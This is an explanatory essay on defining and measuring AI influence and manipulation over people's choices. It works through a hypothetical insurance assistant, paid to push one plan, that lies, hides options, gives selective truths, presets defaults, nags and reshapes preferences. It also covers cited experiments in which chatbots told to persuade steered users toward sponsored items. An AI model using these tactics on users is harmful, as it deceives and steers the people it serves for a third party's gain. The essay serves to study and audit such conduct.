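# Defining AI influence and manipulation over human choice

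## What a choice consists of, and where influence can enter

An AI system influences a person's choice when the person decides differently than they would have without it. A navigation app does this when it reports a closed road, and so does a shopping assistant when it hides the cheaper product. Some of the influence that people object to is usually called manipulation, but there is no agreement on where manipulation begins. Philosophers came to this question mainly through medical consent and advertising. Computer scientists took it up more recently, as people began to ask AI systems for advice about money, health and politics.

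The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, gives a common, rough distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. Manipulation is influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that the person really endorses the new belief. This distinction is a fair start but leaves many cases open. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on open problems with AI systems that act on a user's behalf, concludes that current frameworks do not yet reliably separate helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

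A better definition must start by describing what the influence acts on. Here, "the chooser" means the person who decides, and "the system" means the AI whose influence is in question.

### The four parts of a choice

Suppose a woman must buy health insurance for the coming year, and three plans are on sale. Plan A costs 2,000 dollars and pays every hospital bill. Plan B costs 1,500 but leaves her to pay the first 3,000 dollars of a hospital stay. Plan C costs 1,200 and leaves her to pay the first 5,000. (Any stay would cost more than that.)

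The three plans are her option set, the actions she can take when she decides. She also has beliefs, such as that she has a one-in-ten chance of a hospital stay this year. Her preference is to lose as little money as possible. She also needs some rule for choosing a plan based on her options, beliefs and preferences.

The textbook rule is to prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives as the orthodox view. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the chooser wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If each dollar lost counts as minus one, plan C comes to 0.9 × (−1,200) + 0.1 × (−6,200) = −1,700. Plan B comes to −1,800 and plan A to −2,000, so she should buy C.

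| Plan | Price | Her share of a hospital bill | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Expected cost at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| C | 1,200 | 5,000 | 1,700 | 2,200 |

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to infer utilities from a person's preferences between gambles, without measuring them in dollars. If the chance of hospital is 10 percent, the woman should be indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A. This puts B two thirds of the way up a scale from A to C. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so adding her loss to her neighbour's requires further assumptions, as does totalling the harm a system does to a million users.

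A system can act on each of the four parts. If it takes C off the market, she buys B. If it convinces her that the chance of a hospital stay is one in five, she buys A, as the last column shows. It can also change her preferences without changing her beliefs. If she comes to dread hospital bills so much that each dollar of them counts double, the three totals become 2,000, 2,100 and 2,200, and she again buys A.

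Those are the same totals as in the last column. Doubling the weight she puts on a bill has the same effect on the sum as doubling the chance of getting one, so someone who sees only what she buys cannot tell whether the system changed her beliefs or her desires.

That leaves the rule. Hardly anyone calculates expected utility, and the field of descriptive decision theory studies what people do instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), doubts that expected utility describes real choices date from the mid-twentieth century, and experiments have added to them since the 1960s. For example, *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?* (Johnson, Hassin and colleagues, 2013) reports six experiments in which people had to find the most cost-effective policy on websites modelled on the American health insurance exchanges. Without help,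 they did about as well as chance and gave too much weight to deductibles (the part of a bill the customer pays first) and other out-of-pocket costs. The review *Social Care Insurance* reports that they did significantly better when the site had preselected the most cost-effective plan. The preselection changed only how the plans were presented. A feature of presentation like this, such as a default or the order of the options, is called a frame.

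The four parts can be hard to separate. The philosopher John Broome argues, in defence of consistent preferences, that an option's description should include the context if the context changes how a person perceives the option. On this view, "C, already ticked" and "C, not ticked" could be different options, and the default would change the option set after all. The experiments do not show which description is right.

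### Causes and counterfactuals

Saying that a system influenced a choice is a claim about cause and effect. A causal model is a set of variables, with equations that show how each one depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether meat is on the grill. If someone turns the knob to high, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, it comes out well done.

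A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare." We work it out by replacing the equation for the flame with the value "low" and solving the other equations again. The meat changes, but the knob stays at high because the flame has no effect on it. Replacing an equation in this way is an intervention, and a randomised trial is an attempt at one in real life. When a coin flip determines who takes a drug, education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it.

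We can model the woman's choice of plan in the same way. Suppose she puts her chance of a hospital stay at one in five and would therefore buy A, but an assistant cuts the list she sees to C alone. If we change the list and hold everything else fixed, then in the model she buys C, whereas she would have bought A from the original list. Whether everything else does stay fixed depends on which causes the model includes. A woman who sees a single plan may conclude that no other insurer will take her, in which case the shorter list has also changed her beliefs.

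### The insurance case

This woman's case can serve as a test for any proposed definition. If the system does not act, 50 percent of people like her pick plan A, 30 percent pick B and 20 percent pick C. That split is the baseline. She correctly puts her chance of a hospital stay at one in five and would pick A. But she is using an AI assistant, and an insurer pays the assistant's operator to sell C. The assistant can do any of the following.

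1. It drops A and B from the list.
2. It puts A behind a long form.
3. It states a true and relevant fact about C: the plan covers the clinic she already uses.
4. It states a falsehood: her chance of a hospital stay is one in ten.
5. It tells her only the truths that favour C. She hears about the low price and the clinic, and never about the 5,000 dollars.
6. It makes C the default, ticked in advance, and she can change it with one click.
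7. It nags. Every time she opens the app, it asks whether she is ready to take C.
8. Over months, it teaches her to care more about what C offers, a low monthly price, and less about large bills.

The first act changes the set of options. The second leaves A available but requires her to fill in a form to get it. If the time this takes is worth more than 100 dollars to her, she gives up A and switches to B, her second choice. The act has influenced her even though the insurer behind C gains nothing from her.

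Acts 3, 4 and 5 affect her beliefs. The clinic makes C the best choice if it is worth more than 200 dollars a year to her. The falsehood moves her from the last column of the table to the one before it, where C is cheapest. Under act 5 she has to guess C's hospital bill, and if she guesses that it is similar to B's, she puts C's total at 1,800 dollars and chooses it. Act 8 changes her preferences. Once she counts each dollar of the hospital bill as only half a dollar, the totals are the same as under the falsehood, and she again chooses C.

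The default affects the rule she uses to choose, at least if she tends to keep whatever the form already shows. Nagging is harder to classify because it could work in two ways. It could make every refusal slightly annoying, so that choosing A or B takes more patience, or it could wear her down until she stops comparing plans at all.

Recent reports suggest that this assistant is realistic. *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans* (Casolo, 2026) reports that 48 percent of more than 1,000 Americans surveyed by the insurance broker eHealth had used an AI tool to review health insurance. eHealth also uses AI voice agents to handle its own call volume (Vartabedian, 2026, *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*). In Britain, the comparison site MoneySuperMarket is bringing its insurance comparisons to OpenAI's personal agents (Visavadia, 2026,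 *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT*). Insurers are also opening their sales channels to consumers' own agents, with conditions attached (PYMNTS, 2026, *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms*).

This does not mean that these assistants take money to push a plan. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the public documentation of the major AI products as of May 2026 and found that those with advertising generally label it and keep it separate from the answer. OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic states that Claude will stay ad-free.

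*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides good evidence of what would happen if an operator did give such an instruction. In the experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put the sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one. When a chatbot only showed them first, 26.8 percent did, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book. The two tactics most closely tied to success were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly, which is close to act 5. Choosing a free e-book is a much smaller matter than choosing a year of health insurance.

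### What a definition must do

A useful definition has to sort the eight acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the question of which forms of influence are manipulative the identification question, and separates it from the question of when manipulation is wrong. One old approach sorts influence by what it acts on. Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) divided manipulation into manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz instead distinguished coercion, which acts on a person's options, from manipulation, which acts on how the person decides. Other philosophers look at how the influence works, asking whether it bypasses reason, tricks the person or applies pressure.

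Authors use the same terms differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, classifies manipulation as a kind of persuasion, while other authors treat the two as opposites. Comparing definitions by where they put the eight acts is therefore safer than comparing them by their labels.

The definition must also apply to systems whose aims are uncertain. We can ask a human salesman what he was trying to do, but a system may manipulate people without anyone having intended it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on such cases, which can arise because a system imitates human text that contains manipulation, or because training rewarded clicks or approval. The paper suggests that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour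 affects some objective, but reports that there is no consensus on how to establish this. Suppose the insurance assistant nags because nagging happened to raise sales during training. Nobody instructed it to nag, and it may have no plan. A definition that requires a plan would therefore leave act 7 undecided.

Aims are hard to leave out, however. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. If the agent does this because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, it may well be serving that person, but if it does so mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules on customer behaviour, the same nudge may be exploitative manipulation.

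An outsider, whether a regulator, a researcher or the customer, also has to be able to check the result. Qiu and Mei ask that outsiders be able to find out that an intervention took place and where, estimate what would have happened without it, and discount or reverse its effects. Access is the obvious obstacle. Carroll and colleagues point out that studying a deployed recommender system usually requires the owner's permission, which owners rarely give for research that could embarrass them.

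But even full access to the conversation might not show whether a recommendation suited the shopper. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers and two pairs of headphones, A and B. B is more comfortable, A is much better on another feature, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. One shopper cares most about comfort and the other about A's strong point, but both care more about comfort than about the battery, so both truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender picks B for both. On Li's utility scale, B scores 0.801 and A scores 0.530 for the first shopper, while B scores 0.525 and A scores 0.760 for the second. Because the two transcripts are identical, Li could tell that B was the wrong choice for the second shopper only because the experiment had fixed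 each shopper's preferences in advance. An auditor of a real platform has no such record.

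## Influence as the difference the system made

An auditor can measure the assistant's influence by counting what shoppers who used the assistant bought, counting what a similar group bought without it, and taking the difference. The auditor doesn't need to know what each shopper wanted, whether the assistant was honest, or what it was trying to do. This makes the definition easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish between many of the eight acts.

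### Total variation distance

In the insurance case, the baseline split between plans A, B and C is 50/30/20. Suppose the assistant tells people, truthfully, that C covers the clinic they already use, and the split becomes 20/20/60. The total variation distance between the two splits is half the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs:

½ × (|0.2 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.3| + |0.6 − 0.2|) = ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.4

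The half is there because everyone who leaves one plan joins another, so the sum counts each of them twice. The distance is 0 when the two splits are the same and 1 when they have no plan in common. A distance of 0.4 means at least 40 people in every 100 chose differently because of the assistant.

If the assistant instead ticks C in advance and never mentions the clinic, the split again becomes 20/20/60 and the distance is still 0.4. This time, forty people end up with C because they left the box ticked, not because they learned something useful, so the size of the distance alone doesn't show whether the assistant informed people or steered them. A small distance also doesn't show that an act was harmless, since a lie that fools three people in a hundred scores only 0.03.

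The distance gives only the minimum number of people whose plans changed. If an assistant moves 20 people from A to C and another 20 from C to A, the split stays at 50/30/20 and the distance is zero, yet 40 people have a different plan. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) illustrates this more generally with a toy model of a drug, where the average effect can be very different from the effect on a single patient. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect, but nobody can directly check what would have happened to one patient under the other treatment.

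So if the woman bought C after seeing it ticked, an auditor can tell her only the probability that the default changed her choice. Assuming that the default put nobody off C, 40 of the 60 buyers would otherwise have chosen something else, so that probability is two in three.

### Dahl's definition of power

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a version of this measure in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He held that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do something they would not otherwise do. In his example, a man on a street corner who commands all the drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway, but a policeman does have power if he makes the traffic turn when most of it would have gone straight ahead.

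Dahl measured the amount of one person's power over another as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability of the second person's response if the first person acts, and p₂ is its probability if the first person does not. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98.

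When there are only two possible outcomes, as with Jones, the total variation distance is the absolute value of M. With three plans, M is +0.4 for C, −0.1 for B and −0.3 for A, and the distance is the sum of the positive values, which is 0.4.

Dropping the sign loses the direction of the influence. Dahl imagines a son who would otherwise stay home but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Dahl calls this negative power. An assistant that nagged people about C and drove them to A could have the same total variation distance as one that moved them to C, so an auditor who wants to know which insurer gained should keep the signs.

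Like the distance, the measure does not distinguish coercion from other kinds of influence. Jones reads the book because of a threat, which is coercion, but a professor who made the book sound fascinating could also have raised the chance of his reading it to 99 in a hundred. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, and noted that M does not depend on what the person exercising power intends.

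Comparing amounts of power across settings is also hard. Dahl could get each of ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the people who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought nobody could say who had more power without first deciding that the two groups and the two responses were comparable. Likewise, even if the distance is 0.4 for both health plans and e-books, somebody still has to judge how much each choice matters.

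Dahl's attempt to apply the definition to real data ran into a problem that is instructive for AI. He and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. No systematic record existed of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the senator's own vote instead. By this measure, a senator with no influence who always guessed correctly how the majority would vote, and joined it, would rank highest. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

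Developers often train recommender systems to predict what people will choose, so a recommendation can match a choice without having influenced it. If 90 percent of customers buy the plan that the assistant recommends, it may have persuaded them, or it may have correctly predicted what they would have bought anyway. Sales records alone are not enough to tell which happened, so some customers have to go without the recommendation for comparison.

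### Choosing the baseline

Deciding what those customers should get instead is harder than it looks. Dahl's baseline was a senator who does nothing, but "doing nothing" could mean several things for an insurance assistant, and each gives a different answer. In the table below, the assistant has ticked C in advance and people have split 20/20/60. The splits are invented but plausible.

| Baseline | What people would have used instead | Split (A/B/C) | Distance from 20/20/60 |
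|---|---|---|---|
| No system | A confusing website, where they guess | 33/33/33 | 0.27 |
| Silent system | The assistant's list of plans, without a default or advice | 50/30/20 | 0.40 |
| Neutral system | An assistant that works out each plan's expected cost for them | 70/20/10 | 0.50 |
| Usual adviser | A broker who earns a commission on C | 20/30/50 | 0.10 |

An operator who wanted to look harmless would choose the broker as the comparison. The broker is also the right comparison for someone asking what changes when customers switch from brokers to AI, so choosing it isn't necessarily dishonest. A regulator who wants to know what effect the ticked box had should compare it with the silent list. The neutral assistant is the natural choice for judging how far people ended up from where good advice would have led them, but someone then has to define good advice, so the measure no longer avoids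 questions of value.

Even the silent system can influence the choice, because it has to list one of the plans first. *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) gives a similar example: an AI butler affects a person's later decisions whether it serves breakfast or lets the person go hungry.

Sometimes the choice of baseline makes little difference, as with the persuading chatbot in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. If we count only whether a book was sponsored, this chatbot's distance is 0.39 from the ordinary search page and 0.34 from the chatbot that only showed the sponsored books first. The persuasion had a large effect on either comparison. But both baselines gave the sponsored books a good position, so neither shows what people would have picked from a list in random order.

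Definitions of harm have the same difficulty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the expected harm of an AI's decision as the gain in utility if the AI had made some default decision instead. For the woman buying insurance, C's expected cost is 200 dollars higher than A's. The ticked box therefore costs her an expected 200 dollars if she would have picked A from the silent list, but nothing if the broker would have sold her C anyway.

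One option is to avoid using a "nothing" baseline. Dahl noticed that if a senator sometimes works for bills and sometimes against them, we can add the difference between "for" and "nothing" to the difference between "nothing" and "against", and the "nothing" term cancels. An auditor could similarly compare a version of the assistant that promotes C with a version that argues against it. If 60 percent of customers buy C with the first version and 10 percent with the second, the operator can move C's share by 50 points. This is close to what computer scientists call performative power, a measure of how far a platform could change its users' behaviour. But it describes what the operator could do, and a customer may care more about what the assistant did to her.

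A more ambitious idea is to compare people's conclusions with those they would have reached on their own, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), considers this as a way to distinguish counsel, which pushes people towards the conclusions they would reach this way, from manipulation, which pushes them away. It seems to separate the clinic from the ticked box, because with enough time the woman would have found out about the clinic herself and paid no attention to the box.

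Max Harms has suggested, as a stopgap, comparing a person's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing. Comparing a person's choice with what they would choose given unlimited time to reflect is an improvement because, as Byrnes points out, plain facts can change what people want. But nobody can observe what someone would conclude with unlimited time. Byrnes is also unsure whether such reflection has a well-defined result, or how many people would end up with true beliefs. And if we compare only choices, a lie that gets someone to buy the plan they would have chosen on reflection counts as counsel, which seems wrong.

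### Turner's test

Armstrong's post uses the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's decision not to report a missile warning to ask how an AI could know its effect on our decisions without acting for the sake of that effect. In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Alex Turner suggested looking at whether people's choices still depend on their preferences, rather than at how many people changed their choice. Suppose a person asks an AI for help with buying shoes. If they end up with the blue pair no matter what shoes they originally wanted, Turner wrote, the AI is probably manipulating them. A non-manipulative AI would add to their knowledge and let their preferences determine which pair they buy.

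Turner gave no formula. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, offers one possible illustration. It is the number of bits that learning one thing tells us about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If T is what a person wanted at the start and X is what they chose,

I(T; X) = H(X) − H(X | T)

Here H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is our uncertainty about the choice, and H(X | T) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know what the person wanted.

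Suppose a third of people want A, a third want B and a third want C, and everyone buys what they want. Before we know a person's taste, our uncertainty about their choice is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Once we know their taste, the uncertainty is zero, so the choices carry about 1.58 bits of information about taste. If everyone ends up with C instead, we can predict each person's choice without knowing their taste, so the score is 0 bits.

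This measure can separate the two acts that the total variation distance could not. In the original 50/30/20 split, everyone picks their favourite and the score is 1.49 bits. Suppose that the people who switch to C on hearing about the clinic are exactly those who care enough about it. Their choices still follow from what they wanted at the start, and the new 20/20/60 split scores 1.37 bits. With the ticked box, suppose that 30 of the 50 people who favour A and 10 of the 30 who favour B end up with C out of a habit unrelated to their tastes. The score then falls to 0.61 bits.

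However, the difference depends on what the auditor knows. If the auditor recorded which plan each person favoured at the start but not how much they cared about the clinic, the two cases look identical and both score 0.61. Li's simulated headphone shoppers illustrate how easily such details can be missing from a platform's records.

### Where the test fails

Suppose A and B are frauds that will never pay a claim, and the assistant says so. Everyone buys C, and the score is 0 bits even though the advice was honest and very useful. One commenter put the same objection to Turner, using the example of a shop that tells its customers it has only blue shoes in stock. The commenter chose this example because the shop could be telling the truth, and asked how to distinguish the effects of truth from manipulation. The score cannot distinguish them, because a false warning that A and B are frauds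 also gives 0 bits if people believe it.

The score would be zero even without any AI if C were so much better than the others that everyone chose it. An auditor could address this by measuring how far the score falls, in bits, from a baseline, but would then have to choose the baseline.

Turner wrote "probably", so perhaps we should treat a score near zero as a reason to investigate. Turner later proposed a different condition, non-obstruction, which requires that turning on an AI not leave people less able to achieve any of a range of goals they might have. The honest warning about the frauds meets this condition because it takes away nothing anyone could really have had. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally analyses non-obstruction alongside other conditions for keeping people in charge of AI systems.

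A system that alters people's tastes before they choose causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant has spent months teaching everyone to care about low monthly prices, and on the day of the purchase an auditor asks what each person would buy if they wanted A, B or C. The answers are A, B and C, so the test gives the full 1.58 bits across three equally common hypothetical tastes, even though everyone now wants C and buys it. Brainwashing raises a similar problem for a proposal Byrnes discusses, which identifies agents by their ability to reach predictable ends through means an observer could not have predicted. If an AI brainwashed a person into wanting paperclips, that person would still count as an agent under the proposal if they then made a clever plan to get them.

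Turner's phrase "to begin with" helps here because it refers to the tastes people had before the assistant began influencing them. Relative to those tastes, the score is 0, because everyone ends with C whatever they wanted. But those original tastes may be hard to identify if someone has used an assistant for years. Using the earliest tastes would also count against a person who had come to prefer low monthly prices for good reasons of their own.

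Another commenter doubted that anyone could rely on the counterfactuals. To notice manipulation this way, a person has to work out what they would have done if they had wanted something else, and a capable manipulator could interfere with that reasoning too. The person might then miss the comparison that would have made them suspicious. An outside auditor with a control group is less exposed to this interference but still needs some way to learn people's tastes.

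Turner replied that he was offering his current best way of thinking about manipulation, which left him less confused than his intuition alone, and not a definition that nobody could break however hard they optimised against it. This seems a reasonable defence of the test as an aid to thought, but it would be a poor test to train a system on. An assistant that sold B to everyone who wanted A, C to everyone who wanted B, and A to everyone who wanted C would still score 1.58 bits.

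## Removing options and attaching penalties to them

Dahl's measure gives a professor's threat the same score as an inspiring lecture if both get the student to read the book. We can tell them apart by looking at what the student was still free to do. Joseph Raz similarly argued that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

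The line belongs to a theory of personal autonomy that *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) sets out. An autonomous person needs certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A man stuck in a pit with only trivial choices lacks an adequate range, and so does a hounded woman who can think only about staying alive. Independence is a separate condition because one person can subject another to his will without taking away any option. Losing an option can also be harmless if the option was trivial. On Raz's view, therefore, counting the options that remain, as some measures of freedom of choice do, would not show how bad an act was.

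### Impossible, costly or tedious

Suppose an operator wants its assistant to keep the woman in the insurance case from buying plan A. The assistant can make the purchase impossible, threaten her with something unpleasant if she goes ahead, or make the plan hard to find or tedious to buy.

Philosophers disagree about whether making something impossible is coercion. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* separates physical coercion, which works by force, from volitional coercion, which usually works by threats. J. R. Lucas considered imprisonment the clearest case of coercion, but many philosophers have followed Robert Nozick in studying only threats. Prisons use both force and threats, since walls make escape hard and penalties discourage attempts. The distinction is useful for software because removing a button stops everyone from using it, while a threat can deter only people who know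 about it.

Still, a threat does remove a combination of options, as Joel Feinberg described. Before the robber appears, a passerby can keep both her money and her life, and afterwards she can keep only one of them. But coercion must involve more than removing a combination, because ordinary forms and prices do that too. If plan A requires a long form, a person can't have both plan A and a free evening, and if a shop charges 50 dollars for shoes, a customer can't have the shoes and keep the 50 dollars.

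### Nozick's conditions

Nozick tried to state the conditions for coercion in a 1969 article. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that if she buys A, it will delete the medical records she has stored with it. On Nozick's account, it coerces her into not buying A if all of the following are true.

1. It threatens to bring about a consequence (the deletion) if she buys A, and knows that it is threatening this.
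2. The deletion would make buying A substantially less attractive to her.
3. Part of its reason for deciding on the deletion is that this makes buying A worse for her.
4. She does not buy A.
5. Part of her reason is to avoid the deletion or make it less likely.
6. She knows that the assistant has threatened her.
7. Buying A and losing the records would leave her worse off, and would not merely defeat the purpose of buying A.

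*Coercion* (2026), a university lecture handout, gives the cases behind several of these conditions. Condition 6 comes from a case in which a gunman shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" at a man who has noticed a loose rock overhead. The man takes this for a friendly warning about the rock and stands still out of caution, so he has not been coerced. Condition 7 comes from a case in which someone says he will turn off his hearing aid if you speak another word. You may well stop talking because there would be no point in going on, but speaking would not have hurt you. Condition 5 excludes a case from Kiener's article, in which a robbery victim thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity.

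A threat can meet condition 3 even if the person making it doesn't want compliance. A gunman who has bet that his victim will refuse to pay still coerces a victim who pays, if he fully intends to shoot anyone who refuses. The condition also separates threats from warnings. An employer who tells workers he will close the factory if they vote for a union is warning them if he would prefer to close it in that case and says so only to inform them, but he is threatening them if he decided to close it in order to deter them. Likewise, an assistant that truthfully mentions a gap in plan A's cover is not threatening the user, even if the news puts the user off the plan.

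Conditions 1 and 3 are hard to check in an AI system, which may not have reasons in the relevant sense. Condition 4 is awkward because it means that a threat is coercive only if it succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion lists this as the majority view but notes that success may depend only on the victim's mood that day. An auditor would do better to count both the threats an assistant makes and the customers who give in.

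### Threats, offers and the baseline

Threats and offers have the same form, "I will do this if and only if you do that." "Your money or your life" is robbery from a man in an alley, but it might be a life-saving offer from a pharmaceutical company. The usual test compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. If a passerby keeps her valuables, the robber will hurt her, but normally she could keep them without being hurt, so he is making a threat. If a customer doesn't pay a travel agent, she gets no holiday, but she wouldn't normally get a free one, so the agent is making an offer.

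Some proposals combine an offer with a threat. The assistant might say, "Take C and I'll pay you 50 dollars; take anything else and I'll delete your records." Hillel Steiner called this a throffer. By the usual test it is a threat, because refusing leaves her worse off than she would normally be. We can also work out which half changes her choice. At her true risk of a hospital stay, A costs her an expected 2,000 dollars, B 2,100 and C 2,200. The payment alone would lower the cost of C only to 2,150, so she would still buy A. If the records are worth 300 dollars to her, the threat alone would raise the cost of A to 2,300 and B to 2,400, so she would buy C even without the payment.

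The test depends on what we mean by normal. In Nozick's best-known example, an owner beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating him. In another example, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for 20 dollars now demands a disagreeable task as well.

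| Proposal | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what morality requires |
|---|---|---|
| Robber: your money or your life | Threat | Threat |
| Slave owner: no beating if you do this task | Offer | Threat |
| Dealer: the usual dose, but only if you also do a task | Threat | Offer |

When the two baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline and the addict prefers the usual one, so both proposals are threats. Michael Gorr asked why preferences, if they matter so much, should count only when the baselines differ. But letting preferences decide every case has odd results. Most people would prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts off customers for not paying would be coercing them.

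The usual course of events is also an unreliable baseline. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, repeats Harry Frankfurt's objection that this baseline makes every price rise a threat. If the buyer can get a better price elsewhere, the new price is merely unattractive. Suppose the assistant has always compared plans for free and now does so only for customers who share their medical records with an insurer. Regular users may feel threatened. Whether they have a good complaint depends partly on whether another service would do the comparison for them.

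### The lecherous millionaire

Offers can also leave people with very little choice. In Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986), a millionaire offers to pay for the only surgery that can save a poor woman's child if she becomes his mistress. He didn't cause the illness, and the child would die without his help, so his proposal is an offer. Feinberg compares her options to railway tracks. The millionaire has closed no track and has built a new one, so she can do everything she could do before and has one more option. Yet from her point of view, the choice is the same as if a gunman had pointed a pistol at the child.

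Feinberg concludes that an offer can be coercive and still increase a person's freedom. He argues that most offers, even very good ones, aren't coercive because a coercive offer forces a choice in which at least one alternative is a great evil. A college athlete may find a contract worth millions impossible to refuse, but staying in college is also a good life, so the contract is enticing but not coercive.

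Feinberg measures the pressure on the woman by adding the losses from her two options, rather than taking the difference between them. If becoming the man's mistress is −10 for her and the child's death is −15, the losses total 25 and differ by 5. Alan Fuchs showed that the difference can mislead. He imagined other millionaires who overhear the offer and ask for less and less, until the last wants only a glass of brandy poured. If pouring it is −1, the difference grows to 14, although she is plainly under less coercion. The total falls to 16, correctly ranking the last offer as less coercive than the first.

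Zimmerman would say that the millionaire exploits the woman without coercing her. He thinks an offer coerces only if the person making it is keeping the other person from something better. If an employer on an island offers the inhabitants starvation wages and also stops them from building boats, the right baseline is what they could get if they were able to leave.

Zimmerman's version is useful for software, where the company making the offer often controls the alternatives. Suppose the assistant hides A and B and then takes 100 dollars off C. She is better off than if she paid full price for C, but worse off than if the assistant had not interfered, because C now costs her an expected 2,100 dollars and A would have cost 2,000. Some would say that hiding the plans is coercive and the discount is not, but this may be only a dispute about words. Either way, an auditor who looked only at the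 discount would miss the problem.

### Wertheimer's test

In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer built morality into the definition. On his account, a proposal is coercive if the proposer indicates that refusal will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Threatening to trample someone's flowers unless he commits murder is wrong, but it isn't coercive, because he can reasonably refuse.

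This view explains some otherwise puzzling judgements. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" and "Do your job or I will fire you" both threaten dismissal, but the employer has a right to carry out the threat only in the second case. The view also fits how courts use the idea of coercion to decide whether a person should be bound by a contract or blamed for a crime.

Zimmerman had objected to moral definitions of coercion six years earlier, in response to Nozick's claim that other people coerce a worker into a bad job only if they act outside their rights. Definitions like Nozick's and Wertheimer's make coercion depend on a prior theory of rights. Socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued about whether a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation is acting freely. If coercion requires a violation of rights, they must first settle whether the capitalist system is just,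 and by then it will no longer matter to them whether the wage bargain counts as coercive. Zimmerman also thinks coercion is wrong because it reduces freedom, so on his view a moral baseline gives the wrong explanation of why it is wrong. Another difficulty is that a police officer who says "Drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, even when the officer is entirely in the right.

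The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a case in which the difference between a threat and an offer depends on the missing theory. Someone finds a person drowning and demands an exorbitant sum for an easy, safe rescue. The demand is a threat if the drowning person has a right to be saved, and an offer if not.

Wertheimer largely accepted this dependence, and held that we reach a claim of coercion mostly through moral inquiry. For the insurance assistant, the inquiry would be about what it owes its users. An assistant that advertises itself as comparing every plan on the market plausibly owes the woman a list that includes plan A, while one that openly sells a single insurer's products probably doesn't. Moral definitions have critics, but Kiener notes that these critics often admit they cannot directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid. It seems sensible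 to record the penalty and its size before arguing about rights.

### Options that never appear

Software can keep people from choosing an option without threatening them, by not showing it. If an assistant helping a woman choose insurance leaves out plan A, but the insurer still sells it on its own website, it is unclear whether she has lost that option.

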